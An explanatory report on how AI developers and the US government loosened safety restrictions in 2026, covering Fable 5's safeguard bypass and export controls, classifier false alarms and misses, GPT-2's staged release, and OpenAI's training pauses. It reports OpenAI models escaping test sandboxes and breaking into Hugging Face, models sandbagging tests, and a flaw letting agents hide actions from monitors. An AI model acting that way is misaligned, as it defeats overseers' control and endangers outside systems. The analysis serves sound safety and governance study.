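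OpenAI's framework is more specific about rivals that release equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may reduce its own safeguards, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These rules may soon change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

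The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For safeguards in general, Anthropic must report noteworthy changes and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The chief executive and one designated officer normally approve these risk assessments. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

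Anthropic has often loosened its policy by redefining the danger. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because it now thought the levels of ability it had first chosen did not require them. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm.

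None of these changes followed from a test showing that a particular model was safer than people had feared, though they may have been sensible. Anthropic's largest relaxation had even less to do with the hazard. Before February 2026, the company had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise because a careful developer that paused alone might let careless ones take the lead.

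### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with safety classifiers that redirect risky hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model.

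Amazon researchers found a way around some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies also called. According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. the next day to take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m.

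Export controls normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. This letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that worries about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly contributed to the decision. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*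 (2026), thought the fear had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous official said the company had not taken seriously the requests to fix the problem. An anonymous source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both had an interest in defending their own side.

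On June 26 the government let a list of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

### The evidence for a smaller hazard

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. The company tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the one exploit in the report reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic had said much the same on June 12, adding that other public models could find the vulnerabilities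 without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

This is good evidence that the report's results gave attackers little they did not already have. That conclusion also has some independent support. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the reported abilities as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

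The comparison is still incomplete because Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attempts each model had needed or how much guidance it had received. A model can more easily recognise a flaw in code that somebody already knows to be flawed. The comparison also covers only the results Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials told FOX Business that the bypass had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, whereas Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic's account fits the published evidence better, but results on a handful of easy vulnerabilities can't show that the bypass would have failed on hard ones.

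Anthropic's version is more plausible because Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic release. A bypass can therefore get past the filter and still reach only harmless material. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. If a government treats every bypass as a failure of the safeguards, a developer that blocks more than it needs to will seem to fail more often.

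But the government had reason to worry before anyone had checked the details. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic considered the version without these safeguards too dangerous for public release. If people could easily remove the safeguards, Fable 5 would be equally dangerous. On June 12, only Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling the model, had offered any reassurance. A short suspension while others examined the claim was defensible, though the order covered far more people than the stated fear of foreign spies required.

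### The evidence for a stronger safeguard

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reports 99.9%, and the difference would matter if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it would be about 10%. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

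A high blocking rate for one known technique is weak evidence of protection against techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users got the model back with a stricter filter than before.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic said they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's tests would be the most valuable evidence, because it had no product to sell, but it did not publish them, so the verdict is known only from Anthropic's account. Earlier that month, according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop making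 its evaluations public.

In his letters, Lutnick wrote about safeguards and cooperation. On June 26 he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands. In a June 30 letter, described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

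The case for Fable 5's return therefore rested both on Anthropic's argument that the reported hazard had been small all along and on its strengthening of the safeguard. The government publicly relied on the stronger safeguard and the promises, and did not say that its original fear had been exaggerated.

The reason the controls ended would matter if somebody found another bypass. If they ended because the safeguard improved, a bypass that defeats the new classifier would be a reason to restore them. If they ended because weaker models could do the same things, a new bypass would matter only if it let attackers do something they couldn't do with those models. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its customers can predict which rule the government would apply.

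This was the main complaint of outside critics. Two weeks before the controls ended, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what the threat was and what would remove it. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the department, welcomed the models' return but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

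### If other models can do the same

The argument from comparison is that a restriction is worth only the harm it prevents. Suppose attackers using existing tools cause 100 serious break-ins a year, and releasing a new model would raise this to 102. Developers and regulators call the difference the marginal risk. Keeping the model off the market would prevent two break-ins a year, however alarming its abilities look in isolation. If the release would add none, the restriction would only deprive honest users of the model.

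Anthropic wants to make this reasoning part of a common standard. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. The first of the scale's four criteria is how much the bypass lets a user do that existing tools, including weaker AI models, do not. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could learn the technique. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion.

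One objection is that every release changes what the next one is compared with. Suppose 20 new models in a row each raise the yearly number of break-ins by 5%. Each model would pass the comparison because it adds little to what is already available, but the yearly total would grow from 100 to 265. NASA similarly came to judge each shuttle flight by the damage it had accepted on the previous one.

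OpenAI compares the help a model gives in making biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Because these baselines are fixed, a new model counts as dangerous if it and its predecessors have together made attacks much easier, even if the new model adds little by itself.

But a fixed baseline can also justify pointless restrictions. If a dozen public models already give the same help and nobody can withdraw them, blocking a thirteenth protects no one. A moving baseline estimates what one more release would change, while a fixed one measures the total danger AI has added. A government that can set rules for every developer should consider the total, because it can act on all of them. A single company has more reason to consider the difference its own model makes, though it should include the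 effect on rivals, who may cite its release to defend theirs.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to limits one version of this problem. If each company could make its safeguards slightly weaker than those of the least careful one, safeguards would get weaker with every round. If every company followed OpenAI's rule, the least careful developer would still lead others to weaken their safeguards, but it couldn't use their changes to justify weakening its own further.

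Another objection is that two models can both perform a task but differ widely in how fast and how often they succeed. If an older model finds a certain kind of flaw in 2% of attempts and a newer one in 50%, both would pass a test of whether they can find it, given enough tries. But an attacker who made one attempt on each of 1,000 vulnerable programs would find about 20 flaws with the older model and about 500 with the newer one. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking partly addresses this difference, since it covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. To support a claim that a model adds little, testers should therefore report success rates, time and cost, not just whether each model succeeded once.

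Comparisons also depend on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit, and more skilful testing could not have reversed that result. But Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable 5 is a null result, which a more skilful tester might overturn. In general, a developer who tests a new model half-heartedly is likely to miss new abilities and conclude that the model is similar to the old ones.

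Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims about Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that requests flagged by the classifiers never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The programming tool Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who missed it could mistake the weaker model's score for Fable 5's. Most evaluators used a direct connection, which returned a refusal that some counted as a failure. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, partly because the results depended on internal software and a lot of computing power. It also found that such practices were common in the industry.

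The comparison covers only what the bypass was known to unlock, so even a perfect comparison with Haiku 4.5 could not have justified removing all of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the best human experts.

### How test results go out of date

An old experiment on saccharin can still be informative because the substance hasn't changed since 1977, but a test of one AI model may not apply to its successors. Later in 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal hacking tests. Yet in the document describing the new models' tests, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 would allow some searches for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had blocked. The June comparison can't justify that relaxation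 by itself, because it concerned a weaker model.

A model can also become more dangerous without being changed. Programmers write better software around it that lets it use tools, check its work and try again, and users learn how to get more out of it. OpenAI gives this as its reason for treating a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that shows no dangerous ability when tested in June could show one in December.

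The case for loosening limits can also grow stronger over time, because as public models improve, an older model offers less that people can't get elsewhere. Developers should then retest both the older model and the public ones with the latest software. If they update only the public models' scores, the older model will look safer than it is.

A more troubling problem is that some models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Normally, a null result from a test with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 19. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide its ability, the test would miss the danger 24% of the time, and the factor would fall to about 4.

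Repeating the test would barely help, because a model that hid its ability once would probably do so again. Two null results would give a factor of only about 4.5, and no number of them could raise it above 5. The testers need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of how the model reasons during the test. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

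Developers have begun to set dates for reviewing their evidence. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It used to require a full round of tests every three months, but extended this to six in 2024 because the shorter deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its assessment, and sooner if further training changes a model's abilities, new uses increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons. A government could ask for the same record before it loosens a restriction, so that everyone knows in advance which new results would lead it to restore the restriction.

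## Measured error rates and staged steps: narrowing restrictions on AI systems

In August 2026, five weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic changed the model's filter to let it answer many more questions about biology. The company still believed that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Whether such a change is safe depends on how often the filter blocks harmless requests and, above all, on how often it lets harmful ones through.

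### False alarms and misses

A safety classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a cut-off the developer chooses. A false alarm is a harmless request that it blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through.

The figures below are invented. They describe a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and follow from the common assumption that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The curves are 4 standard deviations apart in the first two rows and 4.8 apart in the last.

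| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 50,000 | 1 |
| Loose cut-off | 7,500 | 6 |
| More accurate classifier | 7,500 | 1 |

With the strict cut-off, the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks only 5% of harmless ones. Still, only about 1 in 500 blocked requests is harmful, because harmless requests are 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. The share of requests judged correctly is a useless measure here for the same reason, since a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

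Loosening the cut-off removes 85% of the false alarms but lets five more harmful requests through. That is 8,500 more harmless requests answered for each extra miss, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 8,500 times as much harm as a needless block. This may well be true of a spam filter, but it is very unlikely to be true if a miss could contribute to an epidemic. Loosening the cut-off further also gains less for each extra miss. Cutting the false alarms from 7,500 to 1,000 would raise the misses from 6 to about 18, which is only about 540 more harmless requests answered for each extra miss.

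A more accurate classifier separates the two groups better, so it can remove the same 85% of false alarms without missing any more harmful requests. If the developer instead kept blocking 50,000 harmless requests, the better classifier would miss only about one harmful request in every 12 million requests of all kinds. A developer who removes the false alarms is therefore choosing to use the whole improvement for convenience and none of it for safety, which is often reasonable.

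Developers can also reduce false alarms by checking who is asking. Suppose that only one request per million from vetted scientists is harmful, instead of 100 per million. The loose cut-off would then miss about one harmful request for every 17 million requests they make, provided nobody steals a scientist's account.

Misses are much harder to count than false alarms, because people complain when a filter blocks their homework, but attackers who get an answer don't report it. Developers therefore have to write harmful test requests and see how many get through. A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. A classifier that misses 6% of harmful requests has a 29% chance of catching all of 20 test requests, but only a 0.2% chance of catching all of 100. The test requests also have to resemble what attackers would write, because a classifier may catch nearly every blunt request and still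 miss many carefully disguised ones.

### Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. Users found the result exasperating. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task.

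Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests passed to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or a symptom, help students, and give doctors more support. It still did not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, because research in these fields can serve both medicine and weapons. Professional biologists and drug developers therefore still couldn't use it for their work.

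Anthropic said that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and did not argue that the hazard was smaller. It also said that the model could give an attacker abilities not available anywhere else. In the dispute over export controls, it argued the opposite, that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do.

The safety margin shrank. Anthropic's diagram shows the filter's boundary moving through it towards the dangerous requests. The company explains that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones. If so, the change resembles the last row of the table more than the middle one.

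The published figures can't confirm this. The number of requests passed to the weaker model fell by 85%, but either a looser cut-off or a better classifier could have caused that. The announcement doesn't say how many requests the old filter had blocked, or what share of harmful requests either version missed. It says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and ambiguous content, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. Anthropic had been more specific in July, when it gave a block rate for its new hacking classifier, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

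The most useful figure would be the miss rate of the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including disguised ones. The set must be the same because Anthropic also rewrote the rules. If a company decides that a kind of question is now acceptable, answering it no longer counts as a miss, so the miss rate can fall even though the filter lets more through. A list of the requests that get through would help attackers a lot, but they would learn little from one overall percentage, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold that figure.

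Even a low miss rate for single requests would not measure the danger from someone splitting a project into questions that each look harmless, which is presumably possible. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A wide margin would stop some of these attempts. Still, a person asking what a blood test means is very unlikely to be building a weapon, and detailed rules, expert review and retraining should make a classifier more accurate. The change was probably sound for everyday medical questions, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it was sound for requests closer to the boundary.

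Anthropic plans to rely on user verification for professionals. It has since introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had tried loosening a restriction in stages seven years earlier. GPT-2 was a model that continued any text a user gave it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld this version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce spam, abuse and fake news. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

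Between these steps, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. It found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full version. It also wanted the release to help researchers learn to detect machine-written text, and to complete a trial of staged release that others could learn from.

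The absence of misuse was weak evidence. People planning a serious disinformation campaign don't usually discuss it on public forums, so OpenAI would probably have missed them, and only the few people with access could have misused the full version before its release. The small difference in credibility was also weak evidence, because the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the last two steps together raised credibility much more than the last one alone.

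But OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to release the model. The likely harm was more spam and fake news, which is bad but not catastrophic, and withholding the model was protecting people less and less. Two graduate students had published their own replica of the full version in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could copy such models without its help.

### Resuming work after a pause

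Restrictions on AI can also apply inside a company, before any customer sees the model. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research runs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

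It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, the model it suspected of dangerous hacking ability. Safety work was due to move first to the new, more secure environments.

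A job had to meet new requirements before it could resume. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its networks so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give access to the internet. For models above a certain level of ability, automated monitors had to watch all training and testing that involved tools. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flagged something worrying. If the flag concerned a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

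Under that last rule, the work stops unless somebody shows that it is safe, so an inconclusive investigation leads to a pause. This slows research, because every unresolved false alarm interrupts it. The monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI published these requirements, deadlines and costs in August, but not how often its monitors miss dangerous behaviour. The miss rate matters because some monitors read the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

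A month later, on September 20, the new controls failed. A model in training, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety argument for this work had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It stopped the run, then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. The harm seems to have been slight, but the failure exposed a weakness in the August review, because checking jobs one by one doesn't help much if they all depend on the same faulty filter.

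OpenAI's conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more testing. Unlike the first condition, the second did not require a particular result, so OpenAI could meet it whatever the tests found. A stricter condition would have required, for example, that skilled testers fail to reach the internet within a set number of hours.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, says that the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of the services still connected in some way to the outside. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

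Finding many flaws shows that the testers are good, but it also suggests that more flaws remain. Engineers can estimate how many by comparing what two independent teams find. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are found by both. The first team caught 10 of the second team's 15, so it has probably found about two thirds of all the flaws. If its 20 flaws are two thirds of the total, the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

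Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

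The decision to resume is easier to defend because OpenAI kept another restriction in place. Its most advanced models now train without internet access, and will until the company considers its safeguards good enough, though it has not said how it will measure that. A model that escapes its immediate environment now faces another barrier before it can harm anyone outside, so the case for resuming doesn't depend on OpenAI having found every flaw.

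OpenAI has also begun to set itself stricter requirements for continuing such work. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on.

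### Dropping a promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped a limit it had placed on itself. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever safety procedures could not keep up.

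Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done little about AI safety and were more interested in growth and competitiveness. Third, future models might need some safeguards that one company could not provide alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

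None of this suggests that the hazard is smaller than feared, and the point about ambiguous tests is closer to a reason for concern. If a developer can no longer show that the risk is low, the break-even formula favours keeping a limit. Anthropic's case depends instead on its claim that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Testing that claim would require evidence of how rivals behave when one company stops, which more tests of Anthropic's own models can't provide. OpenAI's pauses later in the year show that a leading developer can halt some of its most advanced training for about two weeks and then resume, but they are little evidence of what a year-long pause would do.

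The relaxation was smaller than some headlines suggested. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. A footnote to the old promise had also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since this would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause.

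Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. It also moved the threshold at which it had to explain in writing how it had made a model's risks acceptable. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the written explanation is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. In the same month, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the old threshold. The new threshold may be a better measure of danger, but moving a threshold just as a model approaches it makes it much less effective as a limit.

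Critics were mostly concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting those risks would attract far less attention than a pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without offering anything in return, and note that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

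They still came to view the change more favourably as they studied it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair defence of admitting the problem, but a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that time came. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May and could restore the promise in the next version, but it would be much harder to make people believe it again.

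### What makes a step reversible

A developer can accept weaker evidence for loosening a limit if it can quickly tighten the limit again. Quick tightening is easiest when the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Anthropic could restore Fable 5's old biology filter for every user at once if it has kept that filter and the filter still works with the current model.

To find out that something has gone wrong, the developer also needs records of what users and models do, someone to review them, and a definition of a bad result, agreed beforehand. The people watching must also have the authority to act on a suspicion. OpenAI gives its staff this authority through a rule that they should pause a job unless they can rule out a serious problem. The company has since made stopping faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can halt a research model's output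 within 35 seconds of an order, though that doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

Granting permissions in small, separate steps makes it easier to reverse only the step that failed. If a developer opens a model to hospitals one month and to universities the next, it can withdraw access from one group without disturbing the other, and can more easily tell which change caused a problem. If it changes the filter, the model and the set of users at once, it may have to undo all three changes.

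Suppose, however, that users send a model a million biology requests a day, and that the developer moves from the strict cut-off in the table to the loose one. Five more harmful requests get through each day. If the developer notices after a month, users already have about 150 additional harmful answers. Relaxing limits in stages is therefore much safer when the developer can spot an error within hours, such as a model probing a network, than when the error releases knowledge that an attacker can store and use years later.

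A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. The weights are the file of parameters that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on their own machines. They can leave out the developer's safety classifier and train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see what they do with it, make them use a better filter or take the file back.

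Releasing a model's weights requires stronger evidence than running the model on the developer's own computers. Before a release, the developer has to consider what people could do with the model for as long as copies exist, including with software and methods that nobody has invented yet. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it need only be confident about the period until its next review. Open weights have real benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model closely and making users less dependent on one company, but those benefits have to justify a decision that can't be reversed.

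A developer can still release weights in stages by starting with the least capable version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI could not have recalled the 124-million-parameter version if people had misused it, but it could have withheld the larger ones.
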